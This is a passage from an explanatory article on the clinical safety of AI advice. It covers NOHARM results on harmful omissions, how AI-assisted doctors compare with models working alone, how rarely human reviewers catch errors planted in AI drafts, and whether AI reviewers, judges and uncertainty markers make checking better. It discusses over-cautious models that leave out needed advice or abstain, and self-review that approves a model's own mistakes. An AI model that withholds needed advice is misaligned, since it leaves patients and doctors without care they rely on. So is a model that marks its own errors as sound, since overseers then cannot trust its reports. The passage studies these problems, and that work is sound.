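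The same applies to each piece of advice within an answer. A model could leave out a recommendation because it was only 90% sure of it, even though omitting it would be much worse than including it unnecessarily. Nearly all the models in NOHARM had lower recall than precision, meaning that they were worse at including what patients needed than at avoiding what could hurt them. A prompt that encouraged complete advice improved the general-purpose models but made the clinical tools worse.

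NOHARM does not distinguish between a model that says it cannot answer and recommends nothing, and one that gives a confident plan but leaves out a vital blood test. Both could count as the same severe omission, though their consequences can be very different. A doctor who gets no answer knows that she still needs one and can ask a specialist, but an incomplete plan may lead her to think the matter is settled. Abstaining can be the safest choice when there is a good alternative and the user knows to turn to it.

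Some kinds of caution do reduce harm. *Safety reminders reduce unsafe choices in a clinical AI study* (Nordqvist, 2026) describes an experiment led by the New York hospital system Mount Sinai on how 20 models responded to prepared clinical instructions. Brief safety reminders reduced potentially harmful choices from 16.6% to 10.1%, and 19 of the 20 models improved. Like NOHARM, the experiment measured choices, not injuries. Reminding a model to look for danger is also different from making it say less, since a good reminder might prompt it to add the missing blood test.

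Full answers have drawbacks too, and NOHARM measures only some of them. It lowers the score for inappropriate actions and for very long responses, but Wu and colleagues told the raters to consider only medical harm to the patient and to ignore money. *Care recommendations by large language models were associated with higher healthcare costs* (Xi, 2026) reports that across 200 cases, the tests and referrals models recommended cost 3.2 times as much as those physicians recommended. Some of the extra tests may have been worthwhile, but a health service with a fixed budget would have to cut something else to pay for them, which could harm other patients.

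Extra tests can hurt the patient too. For example, a scan may show a harmless abnormality that leads to a biopsy. Brodeur, a researcher on a Harvard study of AI diagnosis, warns in Scientific Frontline's *Study Suggests AI Is Good Enough at Diagnosing Complex Medical Cases* (2026) that a model could get the diagnosis right and still put the patient at risk by suggesting unnecessary tests.

### Choosing a realistic baseline

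Doing nothing is an extreme baseline, because every patient in NOHARM already had a doctor who was concerned enough to write to a specialist. Without a language model, these patients would still have received the specialist's reply, perhaps after a wait, and their own doctor could have begun treatment in the meantime.

Changing the baseline can reverse the conclusion. The table compares a model that has GPT-5.5's rate of 8.9% (89 in every 1,000 cases) with three alternatives. The rates for the doctor and the specialist are invented.

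| What would happen without the model | Cases with potential for severe harm, per 1,000 | Effect of using the model instead |
|---|---|---|
| Nobody acts | 370 | 281 fewer |
| A general doctor decides alone | 150 | 61 fewer |
| A specialist replies promptly | 30 | 59 more |

A hospital could reasonably use this model only at night, when no specialist is available. A rural practice with a six-month wait for a specialist might use it all the time. The 89 cases are just as serious in each setting, but the number of errors that would happen without the model differs.

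Klaus and MacCarthy say that the NOHARM figures should cause alarm, since even the best general-purpose model could cause severe harm almost one time in ten. That is a fair reaction if the alternative is a good doctor, but they are writing about members of the public who ask chatbots for advice, which NOHARM doesn't test directly. Its questions came from doctors, who know which symptoms and test results to include. A patient may leave out a crucial fact, so the models could do worse with the public than they did in the study. The alternative to a chatbot also varies more for the public, because some people would have seen a doctor and others would have ignored the problem.

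Brodeur argues that humans should be the "ultimate baseline" for performance and safety. Medical Brief reports on the Harvard study, which compared doctors with o1, an older OpenAI model. On longer-term treatment plans for five case studies, the model scored 89%, compared with 34% for doctors using conventional resources such as search engines. The gap was much smaller in diagnosis. With minimal information, the model gave the exact or a very close diagnosis in 67% of cases, compared with 50–55% for doctors. With more detail, the figures were 82% and 70–79%, a difference that chance could explain.

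Those results weaken the assumption that an unaided doctor is safer, but they do not measure harm. A doctor who gets fewer diagnoses exactly right might still recognise every emergency. The comparison with doctors also needs to match the task, since a model that far outscores them on written plans may have little advantage in diagnosing a patient whose full details are available.

### Doctors with and without AI

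Few clinics are choosing between a model and no doctor. More often, the choice is between a doctor alone and a doctor who can consult a model. Wu and colleagues tested this with 101 qualified American physicians, most of them in internal, family or emergency medicine. Each wrote management plans for six NOHARM cases, two under each of these conditions:

- *Conventional resources.* The doctor could use internet search and medical reference works but no AI tools.
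- *AI-assisted.* The doctor could chat with GPT-5.4, which was the strongest model on the benchmark at the time when prompted for complete advice, but could use no other AI tool.
- *Any resource.* The doctor could use anything, including chatbots and clinical AI tools.

In this crossover design, every participant works under every condition, which makes the comparison fairer because a particularly good doctor raises the scores in all three. The researchers also varied the order of the conditions, though something a doctor learned from the AI in one case could still have helped her in a later case without it. The study produced 606 plans, 202 per condition, and the researchers marked them the same way as the models' answers.

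Doctors scored higher in both conditions that allowed AI than with conventional resources, and the differences were statistically significant. The paper shows the average scores in a chart but describes the gains in the text as "modest" without giving their size. Its P values indicate that chance is an unlikely explanation for the differences, but they do not show whether the improvement was large enough to matter to patients, so a clinic could not use them to estimate the benefit of buying such a tool.

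Some doctors did not use AI even when they were allowed to. The gap between plans written with AI and plans written without it was wider than the gap between the assigned conditions, but it is weaker evidence because the doctors chose whether to use the tool. Those who used it may already have been more thorough, or may have used it for particular kinds of cases. Comparing the assigned conditions avoids this problem but understates the effect of using AI, because it includes doctors who ignored the tool.

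Those who consulted the model typically sent it one message per case, and the average was 1.8. Sending more messages was not associated with a better plan.

The doctors often left out appropriate actions that the model had suggested. These false rejections reduce the benefit of using a model. Trials of automation bias study the opposite error, in which people increase the harm by accepting suggestions they should have questioned. The doctors also thought of appropriate actions that the model had missed. Wu and colleagues calculate that if the doctors had included the model's good suggestions, the combined plans would have been better than both the doctors' actual plans and the model's own advice.

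As it was, doctors with AI scored below many of the AI systems working alone. A hospital might conclude that the doctors were getting in the way, but the scoring gives several reasons for doubt:

- A doctor may write "treat and review in a week" and have several routine steps in mind, and the marking program may count each unstated step as an omission. Longer responses included more of the appropriate actions, and the penalty for length applied only above about 1,570 characters, so a brief plan was at a disadvantage.
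- Language models suggested the actions on the marking list. A sensible step that only a doctor would think of may not be on it, in which case it earns no credit.
- The doctors could not examine the patients or ask them anything, which are things that a doctor can do and a text-only model can't.
- They were volunteers working on cases with no patient waiting, and they may take more care over their own patients.

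The researchers gave the doctors almost the same instructions as the models, which makes the comparison fairer. It is still unclear how much of the gap would remain in an ordinary clinic.

Several things also have to happen before a written plan injures a patient. NOHARM measures how often the output is wrong and has experts judge how bad the damage could be, but it leaves out two other parts of the formula for expected harm: the chance that someone catches the error and the chance that anyone acts on it. A pharmacist might question a dangerous prescription, or the doctor might order the missing test a week later, when it could still be in time. Neither the 8.9% for GPT-5.5 nor the 37% for doing nothing is therefore the share of patients who would suffer severe harm. Accounting for the missing chances may also reduce the two figures by different proportions, because a pharmacist can see a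 wrong prescription, while nobody may notice a test that was never ordered.

Wu and colleagues say their rates describe the selected cases and are not estimates of how often harm occurs in practice. The cases were mostly puzzling but not urgent, so the results may not hold for hospital patients or for simple visits to a family doctor. To find out whether patients are better off, researchers need to follow them after the advice, as some have done in Kenya.

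## How often do human reviewers catch plausible errors?

The catch rate can decide whether a model makes a clinic safer. The methotrexate example assumed that nurses catch 75% of wrong doses, which left three patients in a thousand taking a wrong dose. If nurses caught only a third, eight in a thousand would take one. That is twice the four in a thousand assumed for nurses writing on their own in the more favourable comparison.

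To measure how often reviewers catch errors, researchers plant known errors in a model's output, give it to people who do that kind of work, and count how many remain after the review. They plant errors because nobody has a complete list of the natural ones, so any that every reviewer missed would go uncounted.

### Doctors editing replies to patients

The experiment closest to the clinic's situation is one that Biro and colleagues published in *npj Digital Medicine* in 2025. According to PcMED Project's *Do Physicians Correctly Identify Errors in AI Generated Responses*, 20 primary care doctors from 13 sites around Baltimore and Washington each read 18 patient messages with AI-drafted replies, which they could edit before "sending". Four of the drafts contained errors, which Medical Economics' *Pros and cons of AI patient portal messages* describes:

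- One draft misspelled the name of a medicine.
- One gave outdated guidance on COVID-19 vaccination.
- One did not treat signs of a possible blood clot as urgent.
- One gave general information about stomach viruses when a child had signs of diabetic ketoacidosis, a life-threatening complication of diabetes.

At least 13 of the 20 doctors missed each error, and on average the doctors caught about one third of the errors. Only five flagged the child's ketoacidosis, and only one dealt with all four errors.

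Between 35% and 45% of the doctors sent the drafts containing errors unedited. Since at least 65% missed each error, at least 20% must have edited the draft and still left the error in. A clinic that counted every edited draft as checked would therefore overestimate how well its staff were reviewing.

The doctors' impressions were no better as a guide. Afterwards, 90% said they trusted the AI's performance, and 75% (15 doctors) thought the drafts were safe to use. At least 14 of those 15 had just sent a patient a reply containing an error.

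The study was small, and four errors are too few to represent everything a model can get wrong. Every doctor also worked from AI drafts, so the results don't show how many would have overlooked the blood clot or the ketoacidosis when writing their own replies.

### Doctors consulting a model that is sometimes wrong

A doctor who asks a model for a second opinion still has to reach her own diagnosis, which might protect her from the model's errors. Qazi and colleagues tested this in Pakistan in the summer of 2025, in *Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians*. All 44 doctors in the study had completed 20 hours of AI training, which covered how to evaluate a model's output critically. Each had 75 minutes to diagnose six written cases and could consult recommendations from ChatGPT-4o as well as ordinary reference material. Half the doctors,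 chosen at random, got unaltered recommendations, and the other half got recommendations with deliberate errors in three of the six cases.

Three doctors marked the answers without knowing which group each participant was in. They scored the diagnoses considered, the evidence for and against each one, and the proposed next steps.

| | Unaltered advice | Errors in three of six cases |
|---|---|---|
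| Diagnostic reasoning score | 84.9% | 73.3% |
| First-choice diagnosis correct | 90.5% | 76.1% |

These averages understate the effect of a wrong recommendation, because both groups got the same advice in the other three cases. If the groups did equally well on those three, the second group scored about 62% on the cases with wrong advice, about 23 points below the first group. NEJM Clinician's *When AI Steers Clinicians Wrong* reports that about 70% of participants in both groups consulted ChatGPT, so the effect on those who read the wrong advice was probably larger.

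Random assignment makes it reasonable to attribute the difference to the planted errors. The trial also shows that 20 hours of training did not fully protect doctors from these errors. The training may have helped, but the trial had no untrained group for comparison.

The trial had no group working without AI, so it cannot show whether the doctors would have done better without ChatGPT. The published results are consistent with doctors scoring either 65% or 80% on their own. If they would have scored 65%, even advice with errors in half the cases helped them on average. If they would have scored 80%, that advice hurt them, but a model would lower their average score only if it were wrong in more than about a fifth of cases.

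Other studies did include unaided work, and they show that wrong advice can be worse than none, at least for people with less experience. In *Automation bias in AI-assisted detection of cerebral aneurysms on time-of-flight MR angiography*, nine readers examined 20 brain scans with and without marks from image-analysis software. Some marks wrongly flagged harmless features as possible aneurysms, which are dangerous bulges in an artery. On those scans, inexperienced readers correctly saw nothing suspicious in 19 of 30 readings without the software but in only 7 of 30 with it. Very experienced readers were correct in 19 of 30 readings both times. *Cognitive reshaping and resurgence of humanness* describes a larger simulation with 223 health professionals. Correct AI advice greatly improved their accuracy, but wrong advice pushed it well below the unaided level.

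### Programmers, office workers and peer reviewers

Program code suits these experiments because researchers can establish whether it works. In *Looks Fine to Me*, Dissanayake, Weerasinghe and colleagues (2026) had 36 people with at least basic Python skills complete six short tasks with an AI coding agent. In two tasks, the agent's code had a *silent defect*, meaning that it was wrong but passed the task's automatic check. The instructions warned participants that this check covered only basic functions.

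In one task, the program had to total a customer's charges, and the defective code ignored refunds instead of subtracting them. Rerunning the supplied example would not reveal the error, but entering a charge and an equal refund would, because the total should then be zero.

Participants fixed 28 of the 71 silent defects for which the researchers had results, a catch rate of 39%. The researchers also traced where each attempt stopped:

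| What the participant did | Attempts |
|---|---|
| Relied on the supplied check alone | 6 |
| Checked further, but only in a general way | 23 |
| Looked for a specific problem, but the wrong one | 5 |
| Produced evidence of the defect but did not recognise it | 5 |
| Recognised the defect but did not fix it | 4 |
| Fixed the defect | 28 |

Participants did some extra checking in 65 of the 71 attempts, so laziness explains few of the misses. Most failures came from checks that could not have exposed the defect, such as asking the agent to "check" its own code without saying what to look for. Participants also had little sense of when they had failed, rating their confidence at 4 or 5 out of 5 in 79% of the attempts that left a defect in place.

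*Programmers Are Poor and Overconfident Judges of LLM-Generated Assertions* (Kaufman and Murali, 2026) also measured how often reviewers reject correct output. In the study, 86 Python programmers reviewed AI-written assertions, which are statements of what should be true at a given point in a program. They rejected 49% of the incorrect assertions and 26% of the correct ones, and were similarly confident in their judgments of both.

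At those rates, review would be frustrating if errors were uncommon. If 50 of 1,000 assertions were wrong, the programmers would catch about 25 of them and reject about 247 correct assertions. A reviewer who raised about ten false alarms for every real error might soon stop reporting suspected errors.

The evidence from office work is less clear. In *An Experimental Comparison of Cognitive Forcing Functions for Execution Plans*, Ghosh, Sarkar and colleagues (2026) gave 214 people AI-written plans and drafts for five tasks, such as tidying up the minutes of a council meeting. Three of the plans had a planted error that carried over into the draft. In the raw results, participants' judgments were correct less often for the flawed work than for the sound work, but the paper's adjusted analysis suggests the opposite.

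Experts reviewing long documents can do far worse than any of these groups. *Use and Effects of LLMs in Peer Review* (2026) describes an experiment at a major machine-learning conference in which only one of 79 human reviews identified a flaw that researchers had inserted. Peer reviewers judge a paper's overall merit and do not usually verify every line, so the figure is a poor estimate of how often someone whose job is to find errors would catch one. It does suggest that a general read-through is not a reliable check.

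### Why reviewers miss errors

Radiologists were studying the problem before hospitals began using language models. In a 2023 experiment by Dratsch and colleagues, radiologists assigned mammograms to categories according to how suspicious they looked, with suggestions that supposedly came from an AI system. The researchers had made some of the suggestions wrong. Sánchez (2026), in *Augmentation or erosion?*, reviews the results by level of experience:

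| Radiologists | Correct when the suggestion was right | Correct when it was wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Inexperienced | 79.7% | 19.8% |
| Moderately experienced | 81.3% | 24.8% |
| Very experienced | 82.3% | 45.5% |

Experience made almost no difference when the suggestion was right. When it was wrong, the most experienced radiologists resisted it more than twice as often as the least experienced, but still erred more than half the time. Dissanayake and colleagues found a similar pattern among programmers, with catch rates of 17% for beginners, 39% for intermediate programmers and 57% for advanced ones, though there were only six beginners and seven advanced programmers. Frequent use of AI agents made no difference, so familiarity with the tool doesn't seem to make up for a lack of subject knowledge.

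Researchers call this effect *automation bias*, the tendency to accept a machine's suggestion with too little scrutiny. The same people can also make the opposite mistake and ignore good advice, as the doctors in NOHARM did. The aneurysm study gives some of the clearest evidence of automation bias because it compared the same readers with and without the software.

A draft can also mislead because it comes first. People who start from a proposed answer tend to adjust it too little, which psychologists call *anchoring*. This could explain why some of Biro's doctors reworded a draft but kept its mistaken assessment of the patient. To separate anchoring from automation bias, researchers would have to give two groups the same wrong draft and tell one of them that a colleague wrote it. None of these experiments did that, so it is unclear whether reviewers trusted the machine too much or would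 have been misled just as easily by a person.

Fluent wording is another likely cause, but the evidence for it is indirect. *Hallucinations in Organization-backed AI advisors* (Blanchard, Garvey and O'Laughlin, 2026) cites evidence that adding an explanation can make people rely more on an answer whether it is right or wrong. Sánchez treats the effect of fluency on doctors as plausible but untested. Qazi's trial could not measure this effect because both groups received fluent advice, although NEJM Clinician presents the trial as being about a "fluency trap". A proper test would present the same error in more and less fluent wording.

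The evidence that time pressure makes reviewers miss more errors is similarly thin. Several of the 12 people whom Dissanayake and colleagues interviewed before their experiment said they checked less when they were in a hurry. In the experiment, participants spent an average of 10.8 minutes on tasks where they dealt with the silent defect and 5.8 minutes on those where they did not. Some of the extra time must have gone on fixing the defect, though, so the gap doesn't prove that slower work catches more errors. Qazi's doctors all had the same 75 minutes, so that study didn't compare time limits. *Cognitive reshaping and resurgence of humanness* describes some evidence that people defer to a machine more when its answer is harder to verify, and a tight deadline would make any answer harder to verify.

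Reviewers become less likely to catch errors as errors become rarer. *Explanatory Engagement Under Rare Anomalous Failure* (2026) summarises well-documented research on human monitoring, which found that people are more likely to miss a signal when it is rare and when they have to watch for a long time. Biro and colleagues suspected this had affected their doctors, since 14 of the 18 drafts were sound.

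The programming experiment suggests that attention may fade quickly. When a silent defect came straight after a task in which the code had visibly failed, participants fixed 12 of 24. With one trouble-free task in between, they fixed 1 of 11. The second figure comes from only six people, and Dissanayake and colleagues call the result suggestive.

*Can Legal AI Know When It Is Wrong?*, a 2026 survey of 380 Indian law students, found that those who had come across invented citations several times rated their own checking at 4.2 out of 5, compared with 2.8 for those who had never seen one. But students who check more will also find more invented citations, so the survey does not show that finding them made students check more.

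It can also be sensible to check less when errors are rarer. *Counting the Bandages* (2026) observed this in an AI reviewer, Claude Sonnet 5.5, which looked up more figures when the researchers told it that errors were more common. Boredom is unlikely to explain that. A human reviewer who relaxes after 50 good drafts may be making the same judgement, but she has to guess the error rate from the errors she has noticed, and the ones she missed make the model seem more accurate than it is.

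A falling catch rate can cancel out an improvement in the model. Suppose that 4% of drafts are wrong and nurses catch 75% of those, so ten wrong replies per thousand reach patients. A new model halves the error rate to 2%, but the nurses now see so few errors that they catch only 40%, and twelve wrong replies per thousand reach patients. In this example, halving the error rate reduces the number of wrong replies that reach patients only if nurses still catch more than 50% of errors.

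Even an alert reviewer can overlook an omission, such as the missing advice about the fever. *From Process to Evidence* (2026) explains why for legal drafting. A lawyer can look up a citation to see whether the case exists, but if the draft leaves out a ruling that decides the matter, the lawyer can find the gap only by redoing the research.

Software has the same difficulty. Litvak (2026), in *How Well Does AI Peer Review Work?*, planted 100 errors in ten psychology papers and ran the papers through leading models and two commercial review tools. Together the systems caught 93 of the errors, and the seven they missed were all omissions. Reviewers can also miss errors that are on the page. In Biro's experiment, at least 13 of the 20 doctors missed the misspelled medicine.

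### Do planted errors give a fair picture?

These experiments probably made errors easier to catch than they would be in ordinary work. The errors were common, occurring in 22% of the drafts in Biro's study and in half the cases that Qazi's second group saw. A clinic using a good model might see one in 50. Participants may also suspect that they are being tested. Dissanayake and colleagues showed participants their results after the first three tasks, and the catch rate rose from 28% in the first half to 51% in the second. One participant said that after failing a task, they thought there "might be a trap in the questions".

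Planted errors can also read oddly, which could alert a careful reader. In *Beyond Imitation* (2026), people examined 50 contradictions that a language model had inserted into research papers. They judged that 34% did not fit the surrounding sentences, but that only 8% sounded obviously AI-generated.

Other features of the studies may have made catch rates lower than they would be in practice. The doctors in Biro's study were not treating real patients, and they might take more care over someone they knew. One of the programmers said the tasks felt unimportant and that they would have checked more if the stakes had been high. The choice of errors affects the catch rate even more. In the programming study, the rate ranged from 8% for one defect to 75% for another, so planting different defects could have produced almost any figure in between.

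Studies of natural errors in older medical software report higher catch rates. *Black Box Warning* describes a study of cases in which computers had wrongly diagnosed atrial fibrillation, an irregular heartbeat, from patients' heart tracings. Clinicians accepted the wrong diagnosis in a quarter of cases, and 10% of cases led to unnecessary drug treatment. *For the record*, a survey of research on AI-written clinical notes, reports that human review of notes produced by speech-recognition software cut the rate of clinically significant errors from 63.6% to 7.8%, a reduction of nearly 90%.

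Reviewers in both settings had advantages that someone checking a language model's output may lack. A doctor can look at the heart tracing, and a doctor who dictated a note knows what it should say. The dictated notes also contained enough errors to keep reviewers alert, and speech-recognition errors are often nonsensical, which makes them easier to notice than a language model's errors, which usually make sense.

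*Who Checks the Citations?* (Liu, Stammbach and Henderson, 2026) reports more than 1,000 court filings with invented citations, and the number was growing each year. Nobody knows how many invented citations lawyers removed before filing, so a catch rate can't be calculated, and the citations that lawyers missed could be a large share of the total or a tiny one.

In real clinics, many wrong drafts also do no harm because nobody sends them. *Utilization of Generative AI-drafted Responses for Managing Patient-Provider Communication* (2025) followed 75 health professionals at a large New York health system and found that they used only 19.4% of the AI drafts. Multiplying Biro's miss rate by the number of drafts a model produces would therefore greatly exaggerate the number of errors that reach patients. Multiplying it by the number of drafts staff use would be more reasonable, although people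 may be better at avoiding bad drafts than at correcting them.

The clinic's nurses' catch rate probably depends on the type of error. A nurse with the prescription open beside the draft is much like a doctor checking her own dictation, and could plausibly catch 75% or more of wrong doses. The missing advice about the fever is closer to the blood clot and the ketoacidosis that most of Biro's doctors overlooked, and the clinic would be unwise to count on a nurse catching even half of such omissions.

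## What makes checking catch more errors?

If the clinic's nurses catch few errors, giving them better ways to check would probably help more than telling them to read more carefully. The programming experiment suggests that telling them to take more care would achieve little, because participants made extra checks in nearly every attempt and still left most of the defects in place. The clinic can mark the doubtful parts of a draft, have a second model read it first, or have a computer compare it with a reliable record.

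### Warnings and prompts for the reviewer

The weakest methods leave all the checking to the reviewer and try to direct her attention. Qazi, Ali and colleagues, who ran the trial of wrong ChatGPT advice in Pakistan, later tested one such method in *Mitigating Automation Bias in Physician-LLM Diagnostic Reasoning Using Behavioral Nudges* (2026). They gave 72 doctors with AI training six written cases with recommendations from ChatGPT-5.1, which the doctors could consult or ignore. The researchers had put clinically significant errors into three of the recommendations. They randomly assigned the doctors to two groups. One group saw only the recommendations. The other also saw ChatGPT's accuracy on standard medical tests, and a percentage rating and a traffic light for each recommendation.

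The trial's entry on ClinicalTrials.Veeva, which has the same title, explains how the light worked. Three models (Claude Sonnet 4.5, Gemini 2.5 Pro and GPT-5.1) each rated their confidence in the recommendation, and the software averaged the ratings. The light was red if the average was below ChatGPT's usual accuracy, orange if it was higher but below 100%, and green only at 100%. For example, if ChatGPT's usual accuracy were 90%, ratings of 95%, 90% and 70% would average 85% and turn the light red.

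Doctors who saw the signals scored 7.6 percentage points higher for their diagnostic reasoning, with a 95% confidence interval from 1.4 to 13.9, so the true benefit could be very small or almost twice the estimate. The score covers all six cases, so if the signals helped only where the advice was wrong, the gain on those three cases was about 15 points. The doctors saw the accuracy figure and the light together, so the trial cannot show which helped.

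The light may also work less well on a model's own mistakes. GPT-5.1 was one of the three raters, and in the trial it rated errors that the researchers had written. It would be more likely to approve an error it had made itself. A reassuring light on a wrong recommendation could then leave a doctor less careful than having no light.

An earlier experiment by MIT and the consultancy Accenture marked the doubtful words themselves. According to Chakraborty (2024), in *Enhancing AI accuracy by nudging users to catch generative AI errors*, 140 of Accenture's research staff took part. Each wrote two summaries of company profiles from text that ChatGPT had produced. MIT Sloan Management Review's *Nudge Users to Catch Generative AI Errors* describes the three versions of the text:

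| Marking | Omissions caught | Extra time compared with no marking |
|---|---|---|
| None | 17% | – |
| Likely errors and omissions | 54% | No significant difference |
| Likely errors, omissions and correct passages | 48% | 43% on one summary, 61% on the other |

Participants without marking also missed more of the false statements, by 31% on the first summary and 10% on the second. Marking the passages that were probably correct took up people's time without helping them find more omissions.

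The gain on omissions is striking because reviewers usually find them hard to catch. The marking could show omissions because the original request to ChatGPT listed what the text should contain, and anything missing appeared in blue below the text. The clinic could similarly compare the draft with the patient's message. If she mentions a fever and the draft does not, the screen could list "fever" below the draft.

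But the tool was hypothetical and people had done some of the marking, so the experiment shows what good marking can achieve. Software does not yet mark text that well. In *SpanUQ* (2026), five people checked 2,000 passages by a small model, Qwen3-14B, against outside sources. An automatic method had labelled 291 of the passages as highly uncertain, and 77.7% of those were wrong. The method and the checkers disagreed on 10.6% of all the passages, which implies that roughly 147 other wrong passages had no such label. The method therefore labelled only about 61% of the wrong passages, and someone who read only the labelled ones would miss the rest.

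Software can also have trouble marking the right passages. *HalluPeer* (2026) tested whether models could locate false passages in reviews of scientific papers. GPT-5.2 did best of the models working from instructions alone, scoring 0.58 out of 1 for marking roughly the right words and 0.46 for marking exactly the right ones.

Another approach is to make people think before they continue. Ghosh and colleagues tested several such prompts in their experiment with AI-written plans. A prompt about the plan's assumptions was the most effective at stopping people from accepting flawed work, without making the task more mentally demanding. Participants thought a "what if" prompt was more helpful, although it was less effective. The Accenture staff also judged themselves poorly. Those who had seen the marking were no more likely than the others to say they had become more aware of what errors to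 look for.

### Having another model review the output

A second model can read every draft in full without getting tired. To measure how many errors such reviewers catch, Zubeldia, Bolliet and colleagues (2026), in *Auditing AI peer reviewers*, planted 357 errors in 15 astrophysics and 15 machine-learning papers, then had 12 AI systems review the papers. The errors ranged from small numerical slips to a citation that reversed the cited paper's conclusion.

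The table gives the share of errors that five of the systems caught in the astrophysics papers. Some received only a one-sentence request for a referee's report, and others received 978 lines of instructions. Claude Code is Anthropic's programming agent, which can run calculations and download papers. Skepthical is the researchers' own system, which combines compulsory checks with models from three companies.

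| Reviewer | Citations | Numbers | Mathematics | General | All errors |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.1 Pro, short request | 4% | 13% | 2% | 27% | 12% |
| Claude Opus 4.7, long instructions | 21% | 79% | 55% | 58% | 53% |
| Claude Code with Opus 4.7, long instructions | 27% | 91% | 71% | 56% | 61% |
| GPT-5.5, long instructions | 18% | 80% | 76% | 73% | 61% |
| Skepthical | 47% | 80% | 74% | 82% | 71% |

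How many errors an AI check catches therefore depends heavily on the model. Two small open models built for reviewing papers caught less than 3% of the errors, even in machine learning, the field they were trained on. Newer models may do better, but a deployer would still have to test its own reviewer.

Claude Code caught 29% of the astrophysics errors when given the short request and 61% when given the long instructions. With the short request, it read each paper and replied. With the long instructions, it wrote and ran 21 programs to check the papers' figures, which it could also have done with the short request.

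Making a check compulsory also helped. Claude Code could download the cited papers but never did. Skepthical has to read them, and it caught far more of the citation errors in astrophysics. It had no such advantage in machine learning, probably because the models had already learned that literature well. Even after reading the cited papers, Skepthical missed about half of the citation errors in both fields.

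Zubeldia and colleagues planted only errors that a reviewer could point to in the text, so their results provide little evidence about omissions. They also used language models to label which errors each reviewer had caught, and a person checked those labels for only one paper.

A reviewer that catches many errors can still do harm by rejecting correct work. For most of the systems, fewer than 10% of the problems they reported in the original papers were false alarms, but their objections to mathematics were false much more often. Among the leading systems, 30% of the objections to mathematics were false in astrophysics and 67% in machine learning.

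Tanveer (2026), in *Reviewer Capability Governs Rejection Targeting, Not Repair Skill*, tracked what happened after a reviewer rejected a model's answers. Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite answered 100 hard mathematics problems and got 52 right. The reviewer accepted or rejected each answer without seeing the solution, and Gemini had one chance to revise each rejected answer.

| Reviewer | Wrong answers rejected | Right answers rejected | Final accuracy |
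|---|---|---|---|
| None | – | – | 52% |
| The same Gemini model | 85% | 35% | 58% |
| gpt-oss-20b, from another developer | 56% | 2% | 64% |
| Llama-3.1-8B, a much weaker model | 4% | 0% | 52% |

The Gemini model caught the most errors when it reviewed its own work, but it also rejected 18 of its 52 right answers. When revising, it made three of these wrong and kept the other 15 despite its own criticism, which limited the damage. The reviewer from another developer caught fewer errors, but its criticism led to 12 corrections and made no right answers wrong. Accuracy after revision was 58% with self-review and 64% with the other reviewer. With only 100 problems, that gap could be due to chance, but the difference in false rejections is too large to be.

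False rejections add up when most of the output is right, as with the programmers who reviewed assertions. If these rates applied to 1,000 drafts, 20 of them wrong, the self-reviewing model would catch 17 wrong drafts and reject about 340 good ones. The other model would catch 11 wrong drafts and reject about 20 good ones.

A system may also have no other answer to use after a checker rejects one. Iyengar (2026), in *Sample, Mix, or Verify?*, examined a programming agent that solved 32.5% of a set of software problems in a single attempt. When a model reviewed the agent's solutions and discarded those that looked doubtful, the share solved fell to 25.1%, because the reviewer rejected correct solutions and the agent could not try again.

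### Why several reviewers can miss the same error

Adding AI reviewers catches more errors only if they miss different ones. Suppose three reviewers each catch 75% of errors, and any one of them can stop a draft. If their mistakes are unrelated, 0.25 × 0.25 × 0.25, or about 1.6%, of errors get through, but if they all miss the same errors, 25% do. Models from different companies learn from similar text, and their mistakes overlap a great deal.

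Kohli (2026), in *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, measured this overlap with nine models from seven model families. In the main test, each model judged 1,000 pairs of sentences, deciding whether the second followed from the first, contradicted it or did neither. Kohli counted an answer as right if it matched the majority view of 100 people. A standard formula then converts the nine judges into an equivalent number of independent ones:

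effective votes = k / (1 + (k − 1) × φ)

Here k is the number of judges and φ is the average correlation between their errors, which is 0 if the errors are unrelated and 1 if they always coincide. In this test φ was 0.391, so the nine judges were worth 9 / (1 + 8 × 0.391), or about 2.2 independent votes. Adding more judges with the same correlation could not raise the total above 1/0.391, or about 2.6.

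The majority vote of the nine models was right on 72.0% of the pairs, and the best single model was right on 71.8%. A majority vote of independent judges with the same individual accuracy would have been right on about 94%. Agreement among the nine was therefore weaker evidence than agreement among independent judges would have been. All nine gave the same answer on 319 pairs, and that answer was wrong on 29 of them. People also disagree about some of these sentences, so a few of the 29 may be matters of opinion.

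Iyengar found the same problem in mathematics, where answers are objectively right or wrong. Of 11,015 wrong answers to one set of problems, a third were marked correct by at least six of eight AI judges. In *Decision Models vs. LLMs as Rubric Judges* (2026), a separate automated judge made 84 high-confidence errors, and the combined verdict of three language models repeated 73 of them.

Extra verdicts can make accepted answers slightly less reliable. On the mathematics problems, one randomly chosen judge accepted 93.1% of right answers and 50.7% of wrong ones, while the majority of nine such verdicts accepted 95.5% of right answers and 53.4% of wrong ones. If half of all answers were right, the share of accepted answers that were right would fall from 64.7% to 64.1%. Nine verdicts worked much better on a set of hard science questions, where they reduced the acceptance of wrong answers by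 a quarter and increased the acceptance of right ones by 7%. Extra verdicts help only if they raise the ratio of accepted right answers to accepted wrong ones. A deployer can find out whether they do by running its judges on a few hundred answers it has already checked.

The clinic would probably gain more from a different kind of check than from a fourth model. A program that compares the dose with the prescription record does not rely on a model's judgement, so it does not share the models' blind spots.

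### Sending only the doubtful cases to an expert

A clinic that cannot afford to have a nurse read every draft could use a cheap automatic reviewer to decide which ones she reads. Hajihashemi and Shen (2026) describe a way to do this in *Online Verification of Language Model Responses Under Cost Constraints*. The automatic reviewer scores each answer from 0 to 1 for how likely it is to be right. The system accepts answers above an upper threshold, rejects those below a lower one, and sends the rest to an expert.

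Suppose 850 of 1,000 drafts score above the upper threshold and 30 score below the lower one. The nurse reads the 120 in between and a random 5% of the other 880, which is 44 more, for a total of 164 drafts instead of 1,000.

Without these random checks, nobody would find out that the automatic reviewer was confidently accepting wrong answers. The system uses what the expert finds to adjust its thresholds. If the clinic wants no more than 5% of wrong drafts to be accepted automatically, the upper threshold rises by 95 units whenever the nurse finds a wrong draft that the system accepted, and falls by 5 units whenever she finds one that it didn't. These changes balance when the system accepts one in every 20 wrong drafts. An error found in a 5% random check counts 20 times because it represents about 19 others that nobody looked at.

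The system can also choose among several automatic reviewers and learn which is the best value, since a cheap one may handle routine questions well but struggle with hard ones. In tests on mathematics, logic and factual questions, Hajihashemi and Shen's method was more accurate and cheaper than using any single reviewer.

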